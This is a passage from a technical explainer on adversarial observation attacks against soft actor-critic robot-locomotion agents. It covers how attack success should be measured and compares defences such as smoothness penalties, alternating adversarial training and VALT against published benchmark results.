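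The same calculation applies to zero successes. BIA never opened the drawer in 50 episodes, but its true success rate could still be as high as 7 percent. Controls need enough episodes too. When Fan and colleagues attacked a small wheeled robot, random noise caused no failures in five runs, but the true failure rate under noise could be as high as 52 percent.

These intervals assume that the episodes are a fair sample of the situations that matter. In a deterministic simulator, a SAC agent that takes its mean action and a deterministic adversary will repeat the same episode from the same starting state. The twenty Hopper episodes were nearly identical, with a standard deviation of 1 in their returns. Running more such episodes would narrow the confidence interval but add little information about how the agent behaves from other starting states. In Yamabe and colleagues' experiments on window-close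 and drawer-close, small budgets produced a mixture of perfect successes and complete failures, which they attribute to the arm's initial state.

Running more episodes also does not show whether another training run would produce an equally vulnerable agent, because the sample size for that question is the number of trained agents. If an attack defeats all five agents tested, the lower limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of vulnerable agents is 48 percent, and if it defeats the only agent tested, the limit is 2.5 percent.

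### A full score cannot rank attacks, and a low one may flatter the agent

When two attacks both reach a 100 percent success rate, the rate doesn't show which is stronger. On Ant, random noise reduced the undefended SAC agent's mean return to 996, while the strongest learned adversary reduced it to −1,953. Both means are far below half the clean return, so both attacks could have success rates near 100 percent if success is defined as cutting the return by at least half.

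Defences also become hard to compare. If one defended agent keeps 5 percent of its return under attack and another keeps 45 percent, both have an attack success rate of 100 percent under the half-loss criterion. Average reward can saturate in the same way. Yamabe and colleagues attacked seven PPO agents on drawer-close, one undefended and six trained with different defences. For six of them, the best attack earned between 4,588 and 4,868 points, close to the 4,868 that the attacker's target policy earned. The experiment could not separate those six agents at an attack budget of 0.3, but a smaller budget might have done so.

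A low success rate may mean only that the attack was poor. Targeted PGD succeeded in at most 16 percent of episodes on nine of the ten Meta-World tasks. SA-RL attacked the same undefended agents at the same budget and reached at least 92 percent on four tasks. PGD had white-box access, which SA-RL did not, but it optimised each step separately, and Yamabe and colleagues found that its loss often remained high after the search.

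The settings of an attack can matter as much as its type. In *Median Temporal Ensembling*, Jiang (2026) tested an adversarial patch, an image pattern that corrupts a robot's camera input. The robots used diffusion policies, which learn from demonstrations, so the results do not measure the robustness of SAC. When Jiang trained the patch with the published settings, the undefended robot succeeded in 18.5 percent of 200 episodes of a can-picking task. Raising only the optimiser's step size cut this to 2.5 percent.

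The stronger patch changed the measured benefit of a defence much more. Jiang fine-tuned the robot's image encoder so that the patch would affect it less. This recovered 44 percent of the performance lost to the published attack, but only 7.3 percent of that lost to the attack with the larger step size. Jiang found that the fine-tuning had made the encoder less sensitive, rather than merely hiding the gradient. An attack with a tiny step size makes little progress against a less sensitive encoder, but a larger step compensates. Testing only at the published settings would therefore have overstated the defence's benefit against the stronger attack by a factor of about six.

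Before comparing defences, an evaluator should therefore strengthen the attack until further changes no longer make it more effective. Jiang found that under a gradient attack on its observations, the undefended robot's success rate was 78 percent with 50 attack iterations, 56 percent with 200 and 64 percent with 500, and settled on 200. Evaluators of SAC agents could tune the number of PGD steps, the number of random starts and the training settings of the learned adversaries in the same way.

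### Could any agent have done well?

An attack that defeats an agent every time may have exploited a flaw in the agent, or it may have made the task impossible. The three-state SA-MDP that Zhang and colleagues built in 2020 shows how to tell these apart. In each state, one of two actions pays a reward of 1, and the right action is not the same in every state. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that always chooses correctly earns

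1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

The adversary reduces this return from 100 to 0 by disguising the states as one another. An agent that ignores its observation and tosses a coin earns 50 on average with or without the attack.

A 100 percent success rate against the first agent does not show that every policy would fail, since the coin-tossing agent keeps half of the maximum under attack. Which agent is better depends on how likely an attack is, which no success rate measures. If a share q of episodes is attacked, the first agent averages 100(1 − q) and the coin-tossing agent averages 50, so the first agent earns more when fewer than half of the episodes are attacked.

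An agent with memory can sometimes solve a task that looks hopeless under attack. In the grid world where an adversary drove the agent into traps, Zhang and colleagues also computed a policy that uses past observations, and it was robust to the same adversary. A single false position can fool an agent that uses only its current observation, but an agent with memory may be able to detect that a series of false positions is inconsistent with its own moves. However, that policy was computed for the adversary it faced, and a new adversary trained against it might do more damage.

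In some tasks, no policy can perform well under attack. The researchers who introduced the SA-MDP acknowledged in 2020 that one can construct an MDP in which neighbouring states all need very different actions. They compared it to computing the parity of a string of bits, where changing any one bit reverses the right answer. If the adversary may change one bit, the observation no longer reveals which answer is correct. Every agent would then fail often, and a high attack success rate would reflect the adversary's budget and the task rather than how well the agent was trained.

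For walking robots, neighbouring states usually call for similar torques, so a good policy can probably still succeed under the small standard budgets. The best evidence comes from the 2020 test on Ant, where a DDPG agent trained to act more smoothly stayed upright in all 50 attacked episodes, while the ordinary DDPG agent stayed upright in none of its attacked episodes. The task was therefore solvable under those attacks, but not necessarily under every attack of that size, because learned adversaries such as SA-RL did not yet exist.

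An attack success rate of 100 percent is most informative when another agent does well on the same task at the same attack budget. If every agent fails, an evaluator can lower the budget until at least one does well and compare the agents at that budget.

### Returns over a range of budgets

The simplest addition to a success rate is a curve of return against ε. Schott and colleagues define their attack on a SAC agent by a radius that can take any value up to a maximum, and Yamabe and colleagues repeated BIA at six budgets from 0.05 to 0.5. A curve shows whether an agent fails gradually or collapses at a particular budget. It also avoids comparing agents at a single ε where the attack success rate is either 0 or 100 percent for every agent.

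The curve also reveals weak attacks. Every perturbation permitted at ε = 0.05 is also permitted at 0.1, so the agent's true worst-case return cannot rise as the budget grows. If the measured return rises by more than sampling error, the search at the larger budget has missed an attack that was available at the smaller one. At ε = 0 the curve must match the clean return, and at a very large ε any agent that relies on its observations should fail. If the curve stays flat even at a very large ε, the attack is probably broken. This test would be useful for the apparently robust SAC agent that drove a car in highway traffic.

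### Rare failures and unlucky training runs

A mean return can obscure rare but severe failures. Random noise reduced the SAC agent's mean return on Walker2d by only 5 percent, but a single early fall in twenty episodes may have caused that loss. If so, the mean return over the worst tenth of episodes, here the worst two, would be about 3,360. For a physical robot, that figure and the 5 percent fall rate are more useful than the overall mean.

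Tail measures require many episodes. If a robot falls in 1 percent of episodes, an evaluator must run 299 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one fall. An evaluator who runs only 20 will see no falls about four times in five.

Training runs vary as well. In the 2021 study that introduced SA-RL, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each method and reported the median. The median of 21 agents is fairly stable, because the sixth-lowest and sixth-highest results enclose the true median with about 97 percent confidence. The whole range would be even more useful to someone who will train only one agent, since half of all training runs turn out worse than the median. The SAC benchmark cannot show this range because it includes only one attacked agent per task.

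### The worst of many attacks

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues also trained 100 to 200 adversaries against each agent, varying the training settings, and kept the most damaging one. Training an adversary can fail for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as an unsuitable learning rate, but one bad choice of settings matters little among 100 attempts. Nakanishi and colleagues made only four attempts for each SAC-trained attack. Their undefended SAC agents still scored lowest under these attacks, and a wider search might well lower the scores further.

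Such searches take a lot of compute. Yamabe and colleagues needed 4.3 hours on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, to train one SA-RL adversary on Meta-World. At that rate, training 100 adversaries for each of 21 agents would occupy one H100 for just over a year. Smaller networks and simpler simulators shorten the training, but few groups will repeat the 2021 protocol for every task and defence. A compromise that needs less compute is to try many adversaries on a few agents, then run the strongest settings on the rest.

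A wider search also increases the downward bias from reporting the lowest score. With 100 equally strong adversaries, the bias is about 2.5 standard errors. Selecting the adversary on one set of episodes and testing it on another gives an unbiased estimate of the agent's score against that adversary. This score is still an upper bound on the agent's true worst case, up to sampling error.

All agents in a comparison should face the same search for adversaries. If an evaluator trains 100 adversaries against a new defence and ten against an old one, the new defence will look weaker relative to the old one than it is. Researchers testing their own defence are more tempted to do the opposite, because they have little incentive to look hard for an attack that breaks it.

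### Attacks that know the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. An evaluation without one shows only that the defence stops attacks designed for some other agent. MAD, for example, is a poor test of an agent that has learned to keep its actions steady. Similarly, a gradient attack on the actor alone ignores any filter that cleans the observation, so the attacker should search for a perturbation that still does harm after filtering.

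Learned adversaries adapt to defences more easily. In SA-RL, everything between the false observation and the next state, including any filter, is part of the adversary's environment. But the attacker must train the adversary against the defended system, because reusing one trained against the undefended agent tests only whether the old attack still works. If the defence has a memory, the adversary's input must also include the contents of that memory, or at least the recent observations that shaped it.

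Jiang's evaluation shows why one adaptive attack may not be enough. The robots tested predict several actions ahead, so each moment is usually covered by seven or eight overlapping predictions. The defence takes their median, which stays within the range of the uncorrupted predictions as long as fewer than half are corrupt. The main attack's objective did not include the median, so Jiang added an attack that targeted it by replacing each corrupted prediction with whatever value moved the median furthest at that moment. On a task called square, with three corrupted queries in every seven, the robot still succeeded in 83.5 percent of episodes.

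Jiang then changed the attack to push the median in the same direction at successive moments, and success fell to 65 percent. Both attacks used full knowledge of the defence and had the same freedom to corrupt predictions, but only the second let small errors build up.

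## Does a smoother policy resist attacks?

One defence against observation attacks is to train a smoother actor, whose actions barely change when the observation moves within the budget. In the 2025 benchmark, a SAC agent trained this way kept 89 percent of its return on Walker2d under the strongest attack, but only 1 percent on Ant.

### A limit on the loss

The argument for smoothness starts from the total variation distance, D_TV, between two action distributions. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of actions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues used it to limit the return that an optimal adversary can take from an agent:

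max over s of [ V(s) − Ṽ(s) ] ≤ C · max over s and ŝ in B(s) of D_TV( π(·|s), π(·|ŝ) )

C = 2 [ 1 + γ/(1−γ)² ] R_max

V is the expected discounted return without an attack, Ṽ is the same quantity under the optimal adversary, and R_max is the largest absolute reward for one step. If no permitted observation changes the action distribution, the right-hand side is zero and the attack does not reduce the agent's expected return.

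The constant C is large because errors have lasting consequences. Suppose the distance is at most D in every state. The attack then changes the action with probability at most D at each step, so the probability that the robot has left its normal course by step t is at most (t + 1)D. In the worst case, one wrong action spoils every later reward, at a cost of up to 2R_max per step. Adding up these losses with their discounts gives 2R_max D/(1−γ)². (The published constant is slightly smaller because one step of the proof omits a factor of 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 the difference is only 1 percent.)

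With γ = 0.99, the value in the SAC benchmark, C is about 20,000 R_max. But a discounted return always lies between −100 R_max and 100 R_max, so no attack can reduce it by more than 200 R_max, and the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.01. For a single Gaussian action with a fixed spread, that requires that the attacker can't move the mean by more than 2.5 percent of a standard deviation in any state. The bound is this loose because it has to hold in every environment, including one where a single wrong action is fatal, whereas a walking robot recovers from most small errors.

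The bound limits only how much return a SAC agent loses relative to its own return without an attack, so an agent that ignores its observations satisfies it but may still perform poorly. The bound is also useful only when the agent samples its actions. If the agent always takes its mean action, any change in that action raises D_TV to 1.

### From the bound to a training penalty

Total variation distance is hard to compute for most distributions, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with the KL divergence. The two are related by Pinsker's inequality, D_TV ≤ √(KL/2), so a small divergence guarantees a small distance. In the SAC form that Nakanishi and colleagues give, the actor minimises its ordinary loss plus a smoothness regulariser with weight κ:

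α log π(a|s) − min(Q₁(s,a), Q₂(s,a)) + κ · max over ŝ in B(s) of KL( π(·|s) ‖ π(·|ŝ) )

The algorithm averages this loss over a batch of states from the replay buffer, but the bound depends on the worst state. The actor may therefore still react sharply in states that rarely occur.

In the earlier example, where the actor outputs tanh(2x − y), an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can shift the value inside the tanh by up to 0.3. If the standard deviation before squashing is 0.5, the largest KL divergence is 0.3²/(2 × 0.5²) = 0.18. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation distance to 0.30, and the actual distance is 0.24. If the penalty halves both coefficients, giving x − 0.5y, the divergence falls to 0.045, but the actor's response to real changes in x and y is also halved. A robot that needs quick, strong corrections will therefore lose some of its clean return.

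The actor can achieve the same reduction by doubling its spread, which doesn't help an agent that acts with its mean. The penalty also doesn't account for saturation in the joints. Moving an inner value from 3 to 3.3 changes the torque by only 0.002, but the divergence at the same spread is again 0.18. For DDPG, whose policy is deterministic, Zhang and colleagues penalise the distance between the two actions. A SAC version that penalised the change in tanh(μ) would avoid both problems.

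### Two ways to find the largest change

Finding the maximum inside the penalty is the same problem that the MAD attack solves, and training has to solve it again for every state in every batch. One method is to run the attack's noisy gradient steps. Zhang and colleagues found ten steps sufficient for PPO and DDPG. But the search may miss the worst observation. Training then reduces an underestimate of the maximum, which can leave the policy vulnerable.

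The other method, convex relaxation, computes an upper limit on the change for all permitted observations at once. A rectified linear unit outputs max(0, z). If the attacker can move z anywhere between −1 and 1, the unit's possible input-output pairs form a bent line from (−1, 0) through (0, 0) to (1, 1). The relaxation allows every point in the triangle with those corners, so at z = 0 it permits outputs up to 0.5, although the real output is 0. This simplification lets a program carry limits through the network layer by layer. The penalty reduces the final limit, which the true maximum change cannot exceed. However, the overestimates from each layer add up, so the penalty may penalize changes that no attacker could cause.

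The least demanding relaxation needs about twice the computation of an ordinary pass through the network, but its bounds are very loose and training with it tends to be unstable. Zhang and colleagues used a tighter version that needs about three times the computation of an ordinary pass. Ten gradient steps need ten forward and ten backward passes. Total training time grows by less than these figures suggest, because the simulator also takes time. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, training DDPG on Ant went from 6.1 hours to 8.2 with gradient steps and 7.7 with relaxation. Training PPO on Humanoid went from 4.6 hours to 11.0 with gradient steps and 20.3 with relaxation.

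Relaxation offers the stronger guarantee, but it did not reliably produce a more robust agent. With PPO, gradient steps gave a higher worst score than relaxation on all three tasks. With DDPG, gradient steps did better on Ant and Hopper, while relaxation did better on Walker2d and on balancing a pendulum.

Relaxation can also certify a trained agent by proving that no permitted observation moves its action further than a stated distance. Certifying the return is much harder because it requires a limit on how the robot's body responds to every possible sequence of altered actions. Zhang and colleagues certified the return for episodes of the Atari game Pong by proving that the agent's choice from a short list of actions never changed. This proof does not work for a SAC agent because its torques nearly always change a little under attack.

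### The first SAC results, from 2020

The same group's 2020 test of SAC also covered agents trained with the penalty, and the table again shows median results.

| Task | Worst score without the penalty | Worst score with it | Clean return with it | Change in clean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 808 | 1,478 | 3,553 | +2% |
| Walker2d | 1,725 | 3,854 | 4,126 | −6% |
| Ant | −212 | 1,940 | 4,728 | −10% |

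The penalty raised the worst score on every task but modestly reduced clean return. Under attack, the Walker2d agent kept 93 percent of its clean return, while the other two agents kept about 41 percent. A learned adversary might have reduced all three scores further.

### Robust-SAC in the 2025 benchmark

Nakanishi and colleagues use the name Robust-SAC for their SAC agent with the penalty. In the table, the lowest of four mean returns is in the column for learned adversaries.

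| Task | No attack | Uniform noise | MAD | minQ | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversaries | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 6,350 | 6,127 | 5,837 | 2,601 | 3,183 | 2,026 | 2,026 |
| Hopper | 3,237 | 3,234 | 3,237 | 2,947 | 3,290 | 2,952 | 2,947 |
| Walker2d | 5,840 | 5,824 | 5,784 | 5,180 | 5,766 | 5,432 | 5,180 |
| Ant | 6,790 | 6,117 | 4,847 | 1,687 | 937 | 68 | 68 |

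The clearest success was on Walker2d, where the worst score rose from 337 to 5,180 and the clean return fell by only 26 points. The 2020 test, which used an independent implementation, also had its best result on this task. Walker2d's small perturbation budget may be part of the reason, since the actor has to stay steady over a smaller range of observations.

On HalfCheetah, the penalty raised the worst score by about 2,100 points but reduced the clean return by 42 percent. Under uniform noise, Robust-SAC scored slightly less than the undefended agent, which had a much higher clean return. The undefended agent is therefore the better choice if sensors are expected to be noisy but no attacker is expected. If each episode is either clean or under the strongest attack, Robust-SAC has a higher average return only when at least 69 percent of episodes are attacked. A smaller κ might give a better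 compromise, but the benchmark includes only one Robust-SAC agent per task. Smoothing can also raise clean returns. Zhang and colleagues found that the penalty raised DDPG's clean return on Walker2d from 1,870 to as much as 4,540.

The penalty had almost no effect on Hopper, where the worst score fell by 32 points. The undefended agent had already kept 93 percent of its return, so there was little to gain. In 2020, when the undefended Hopper agent was much more fragile, the penalty nearly doubled its worst score.

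On Ant, an actor smooth enough to withstand noise was still vulnerable to deliberate attack. Robust-SAC lost only 10 percent of its return to noise, compared with 85 percent for the undefended agent, but PA-AD reduced Robust-SAC's return to 68, less than the robot would earn by standing still for a hundred steps. The number of observation coordinates may explain why the attack did so much more damage than noise, because a deliberate perturbation has a greater advantage over noise when it can combine changes to more coordinates.

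The same kind of penalty affected PPO agents differently. In the same benchmark, it raised PPO's worst score on Ant from −404 to 3,196, but the score on Walker2d fell from 540 to 281. The robot's body and the budget alone therefore do not determine whether smoothing works. The PPO agents' memory of past observations may have helped on Ant.

The Walker2d result for PPO also shows that a smooth agent can score well under some attacks and still be vulnerable to others. The PPO agent scored at least 3,967 under every attack except the two SAC-trained adversaries, which reduced its score to below 300. Robust-SAC, which is also smooth, scored at least 5,432 on Walker2d against adversaries trained in the same way.

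### Why smoothness does not teach caution

The penalty limits how far an attacker can push the action, but not how much return the agent loses from each push. A small torque error may be harmless while all four of the robot's feet are on the ground but make it fall mid-stride. The penalty includes neither the reward nor a model of the robot's body, so it is the same for both errors if they change the action distribution equally.

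Nakanishi and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that has to cross a deep valley by either a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wide one. The short bridge is better in clear weather, but the wide one is safer in fog.

Suppose an agent can cross a short, narrow bridge for 100 points or a long, wide one for 90, and a fall earns nothing. False observations can push the agent up to 20 centimetres off course. The narrow bridge leaves a margin of 5 centimetres on each side, and the wide one leaves 50. If smoothness training halves the possible error to 10 centimetres, an attacker can still make the agent fall from the narrow bridge. The agent was already safe on the wide one. The best defence is to take the wide bridge, which earns 10 fewer points when there is no attack but saves 90 under attack.

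The penalty gives the agent no direct reason to make that choice. If steering is equally sensitive on both bridges, the penalty is the same on both, and the agent still prefers the one with the higher clean return. The penalty could favour the wide bridge indirectly if crossing the narrow one required sharper corrections, but that would depend on how the agent steers and not on the danger of falling. A stronger penalty might eventually reduce the error below 5 centimetres, but the agent might then respond too weakly to walk straight.

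SAC uses its critic to learn which route is better. Robust-SAC's critic still estimates returns as if observations were accurate, so the narrow bridge keeps its value of 100. To prefer the wide bridge, the agent needs a critic that estimates returns under continued attack.

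## Does training against an adversary make the agent robust?

Training against an adversary can make a SAC agent far more robust, but the result depends heavily on how the adversary learns. In the 2025 benchmark by Nakanishi and colleagues, the agent trained with the best method on HalfCheetah kept 77 percent of its clean return under the strongest attack, while an undefended agent kept none. The most obvious method, training a separate adversary alongside the agent, had a lower worst score than the smoothness penalty on three of the four tasks.

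### Alternating training

Zhang and colleagues introduced alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) in 2021, in the same paper as SA-RL. ATLA looks for the policy that does best under its own worst adversary:

max over π of min over ν of J(ν, π)

J is the expected discounted return when the adversary ν chooses the observations and the policy π chooses the actions. Training repeats two steps:

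1. Freeze the agent and train the adversary, by reinforcement learning, to lower the agent's return.
2. Freeze the adversary and train the agent on the false observations that the adversary produces.

An agent that usually takes a narrow bridge would keep falling off it when trained against the adversary in step 2, so it could learn to take the wide one. A smoothness penalty doesn't give it that experience. The adversary then has to be retrained, as in step 1, because the new agent has new weaknesses. Ideally, the process ends at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, but two neural networks trained in alternation may never reach one.

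ATLA made PPO more robust in the 2025 benchmark, raising its worst score on all four tasks, for example from −128 to 3,504 on HalfCheetah and from −404 to 2,408 on Ant. Three of the four ATLA agents also trained with a smoothness penalty, so alternation does not account for all of the improvement. On Ant, PPO with the penalty alone had a higher worst score, 3,196. ATLA also needs new episodes for both the agent and the adversary, which doubled the simulator steps to 20 million on Ant and 10 million on the other tasks.

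### Why it fits SAC badly

Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024), in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*, attribute the difficulty to outdated experience. An adversary's records have the form (s, ŝ, −r, s′), where s′ depends on the torque the agent chose after receiving ŝ. Unlike the agent's own records, these can become invalid when the agent's policy changes, because the new policy may choose a different torque.

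SAC updates its policy so often that an adversary's recorded experience starts to go out of date immediately. On HalfCheetah, the replay buffer is large enough to keep every step, so at the end of training it still contains experience from the untrained agent. An adversary that learned from the whole buffer would partly be learning to attack earlier versions of the agent.

Nakanishi and colleagues built SAC-PPO to avoid this problem. The agent learns with SAC, while the adversary learns with PPO, using only new episodes against the current agent. In each round, the adversary trains on 2,048 steps, and the agent then takes about 410 steps on HalfCheetah. Training the adversary adds 5 million steps on three tasks, including HalfCheetah, and 10 million on Ant. HalfCheetah therefore needs 6 million steps in total, compared with 1 million for ordinary SAC.

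| Task | Simulator steps | Clean return | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 6M | 7,487 | 1,823 |
| Hopper | 5.5M | 3,359 | 3,198 |
| Walker2d | 6.5M | 3,493 | 1,343 |
| Ant | 13M | 6,351 | −354 |

The worst scores were all higher than those of undefended SAC, but only the Hopper agent beat Robust-SAC, the version with just a smoothness penalty. On Walker2d, SAC-PPO's clean return was also 40 percent lower than the undefended agent's. Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that the equilibrium is a sharp saddle point, which training can reach only if the agent and the adversary learn at well-matched speeds.

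### One critic for both sides

The method that Nakanishi and colleagues propose instead, virtual alternative training (VALT), needs no episodes for the adversary. It begins with a softer adversary, which draws the false observation ŝ from a distribution ν(·|s) and pays a cost if that distribution strays from a reference distribution p. In the experiments, p is uniform over the permitted observations. The adversary minimises

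E[ V(s,ŝ) ] + α_A KL( ν(·|s) ‖ p(·|s) )

V(s,ŝ) is the value, including the entropy bonus, of being in state s when the agent acts on ŝ. The constant α_A is the adversary's temperature. The solution is

ν(ŝ|s) ∝ p(ŝ|s) exp( −V(s,ŝ)/α_A )

For example, suppose the adversary can choose among three observations, which leave the agent with values of 88, 96 and 100. At a temperature of 4, it chooses them with probabilities of 84, 11 and 4 percent. At a temperature of 1,000, its choice is almost uniform, so it behaves like random noise. As the temperature approaches zero, it always chooses the observation that is worst for the agent.

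The adversary needs to know how much each false observation would cost the agent. ATLA trains a separate value network to estimate this, but VALT uses the agent's critic. The adversary's reward is −r, and both sides share the same future, so the value of ŝ to the adversary is just the agent's value with the sign reversed:

Q_adv(s,ŝ) = −E[ Q(s,a) ], with a drawn from π(·|ŝ)

To evaluate ŝ, the algorithm passes it through the current actor and uses the critic to rate the resulting action in the true state. It therefore doesn't rely on outdated records of how earlier agents responded to ŝ.

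The critic must estimate returns under continued attack for this to work. VALT therefore changes SAC's target value:

y = r + γ [ min(Q̄₁(s′,a′), Q̄₂(s′,a′)) − α log π(a′|ŝ′) ]

The adversary draws a false observation ŝ′ from ν(·|s′), and the agent draws its action a′ from π(·|ŝ′). The critic still receives the true state s′. After training, the critic assigns a low value to a narrow bridge if false observations would make the agent fall from it.

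Nakanishi and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, repeated updates of this kind converge and the agent's and adversary's values mirror each other. Their theory includes the adversary's KL penalty in the target, but their published training equations omit it. They also prove that the actor's update improves the policy against a fixed adversary. That proof assumes the new policy can match the actions favored by the critic's values in every true state, which is impossible if the adversary produces the same false observation in two states that need different actions. The theory therefore does not guarantee that the complete algorithm finds a robust policy.

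### The two VALT algorithms

Both versions of VALT follow the same loop:

1. The agent acts in the simulator, on true or false observations, and stores (s, a, r, s′) in the replay buffer.
2. The algorithm draws a batch of records. For each next state s′, the adversary supplies ŝ′, and the critic moves towards the target above.
3. For each state s in the same records, the adversary supplies ŝ. The actor chooses an action from ŝ, and its weights change to raise the critic's rating of that action in s, plus the entropy bonus.
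4. The adversary adapts to the new actor and critic.

The versions differ in how they produce ŝ. VALT-SOFT trains an adversary network like SAC's actor, except that it outputs a perturbation. The network minimises

α_A log ν(ŝ|s) + min(Q₁(s,a), Q₂(s,a)) − α log π(a|ŝ)

over states from the replay buffer. The temperature α_A is between 2 and 8, depending on the task. Every 2,000 steps, or every 1,000 on Ant, the algorithm resets the network and trains it again from scratch, which may keep it from settling on one kind of attack.

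VALT-EPS finds a harmful observation with two steps of projected gradient descent on the minQ objective, starting from a random point, rather than with an adversary network. It uses that observation with probability κ_w and uniform noise otherwise. The probability rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the agent faces weak attacks while it is still learning to walk. Running the gradient search at every simulator step would be slow, so VALT-EPS collects its data with uniform noise.

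The 2024 preprint already contained both ideas. Its "soft worst attack" drew a limited number of candidate observations from p and favoured those with the lowest values, whereas VALT-SOFT trains a network to produce low-value observations. Ant's observations have 111 coordinates, so random candidates rarely come close to the worst perturbation, and a network may work better there. In the preprint, p could also be a Gaussian or another realistic noise distribution, which an engineer could fit to a sensor.

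VALT saves simulator steps but not computation. Training on Ant took 12.8 hours for ordinary SAC, 30.1 for VALT-EPS, 31.0 for VALT-SOFT and 47.9 for SAC-PPO. VALT would save more time relative to SAC-PPO on a slower simulator.

### The actor has to practise too

WocaR, which Liang and colleagues published in 2022, also avoids training an adversary. It adds a second critic that estimates the return if every later observation is the worst one permitted:

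Q_w(s,a) = r + γ min over ŝ′ in B(s′) of Q_w(s′, μ(ŝ′))

The actor then maximises a weighted average of the ordinary critic and Q_w. WocaR-PPO's worst score on Walker2d was 3,791, the highest of any PPO agent, but on Ant it scored −637, below undefended PPO.

Nakanishi and colleagues tried two ways of adding WocaR to SAC. Both versions learned simple pendulum tasks and improved early in training on the walking robots, but training deteriorated on all four tasks as the permitted perturbation grew. Tighter limits on the agent's possible actions did not help.

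Their explanation is that WocaR-SAC's critic assumes an attack while its actor practises only on true observations. The actor never learns to respond well to false ones, so Q_w keeps falling, and the actor then learns from increasingly pessimistic estimates. An experiment on Ant supports this. Nakanishi and colleagues removed the adversary from either the critic's update or the actor's:

| Where VALT uses the adversary | Smoothness penalty | VALT-EPS, clean | VALT-EPS, worst | VALT-SOFT, clean | VALT-SOFT, worst |
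|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both updates | no | 6,251 | 741 | 3,293 | 74 |
| Actor's update only | no | 6,318 | 1,128 | 4,917 | 157 |
| Critic's update only | no | 3 | −10 | 993 | −795 |
| Both updates | yes | 6,332 | 1,487 | 6,719 | 2,757 |
| Actor's update only | yes | 6,204 | 1,155 | 6,590 | 1,398 |

With the adversary only in the critic's update, the agents barely learned to walk. Removing it from the critic's update mattered less. Without a smoothness penalty, the removal did no harm. With the penalty, it halved VALT-SOFT's worst score, but the drop for VALT-EPS was within sampling error. Much of VALT's benefit on Ant may therefore come from practice with false observations rather than from better long-term estimates.

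### How much of the data should come from attacked episodes?

VALT can generate false observations for any state in the replay buffer, but the agent has to reach those states while collecting data. If it collects all its data on true observations, the buffer mostly contains states in which the robot is walking well, so the critic learns little about recovering from a stumble. If the agent always acts on false observations, it may not learn to walk at all.

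Nakanishi and colleagues found that an equal mix of the two generally worked well. They measured the effect for VALT-SOFT on two tasks:

| Task | Data collected under attack | Clean return | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, without the smoothness penalty | none | 9,083 | 1,290 |
| HalfCheetah, without the smoothness penalty | half | 7,782 | 2,660 |
| HalfCheetah, without the smoothness penalty | all | 6,100 | 3,329 |
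| Ant, with the smoothness penalty | none | 6,062 | 40 |
| Ant, with the smoothness penalty | half | 6,719 | 2,757 |
| Ant, with the smoothness penalty | all | 6,069 | 2,908 |
| Ant, with the smoothness penalty | all, with a gradually strengthening adversary | 6,420 | 3,022 |

On HalfCheetah, collecting more attacked data made the agent more robust but lowered its clean return. On Ant, an agent that collected no attacked data had almost no robustness to attacks, even though its actor and critic had both trained with an adversary.

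Nakanishi and colleagues report in their main text that training on Ant breaks down from excessive pessimism when all the data come from attacked episodes. In their appendix, however, three of eight training runs got stuck with poor policies, compared with a typical two of eight, and the median agent had a slightly higher worst score than with the equal mix. One extra failure in eight runs is weak evidence that training breaks down. Gradually lowering the adversary's temperature from 1,000 to 4 made learning stable in all eight runs, so the timing of strong attacks may matter more than their share of the data.

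### Does VALT beat the other defences?

Nakanishi and colleagues claim "exceptional robustness" for VALT on all four tasks and say it outperforms Robust-SAC and SAC-PPO. The table gives each defended agent's worst score across attacks. PA-ATLA is ATLA with PA-AD as the adversary.

| Training method | Steps on HalfCheetah | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-PPO | 5M | 2,839 | 1,528 | 281 | 3,196 |
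| ATLA-PPO | 10M | 3,504 | 1,806 | 2,359 | 2,408 |
| PA-ATLA-PPO | 10M | 3,235 | 1,020 | 1,625 | 2,700 |
| WocaR-PPO | 2M | 1,566 | 1,575 | 3,791 | −637 |
| Robust-SAC | 1M | 2,026 | 2,947 | 5,180 | 68 |
| SAC-PPO | 6M | 1,823 | 3,198 | 1,343 | −354 |
| VALT-EPS | 1M | 4,647 | 3,212 | 3,442 | 1,487 |
| VALT-SOFT | 1M | 3,584 | 2,986 | 4,981 | 2,757 |

The claim holds on HalfCheetah, where VALT-EPS scored over 1,100 points more than the best PPO agent with a tenth as many simulator steps. Hopper is a poor test of any SAC defence, because the undefended agent already scored 2,979.

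On Walker2d, Robust-SAC scored highest. Its 199-point lead over VALT-SOFT is well within sampling error, but its 1,738-point lead over VALT-EPS is about three standard errors. On Ant, Robust-PPO scored highest, 439 points above VALT-SOFT. That lead is only 1.5 standard errors, and Robust-PPO trained for 10 million steps, compared with 3 million for VALT-SOFT. Of the two, only VALT-SOFT was tested against the minQ attack, which produced its worst score. Without minQ, its worst score would have been 3,088, almost level with Robust-PPO's.

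No single VALT version supports the whole claim. VALT-EPS was better on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and VALT-SOFT was better on Walker2d and Ant. A designer choosing one in advance would have good reason to prefer VALT-SOFT, which did much better than Robust-SAC on HalfCheetah and Ant and about as well on Hopper and Walker2d.

The choice of settings also favours the reported VALT scores. Nakanishi and colleagues trained both versions with and without a smoothness penalty, attacked all the resulting agents, and used the more robust one in the main comparison:

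| Worst score | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VALT-EPS, no penalty | 2,416 | 1,391 | 3,442 | 741 |
| VALT-EPS, with penalty | 4,647 | 3,212 | 323 | 1,487 |
| VALT-SOFT, no penalty | 3,329 | 650 | 4,981 | 74 |
| VALT-SOFT, with penalty | 3,584 | 2,986 | 2,838 | 2,757 |

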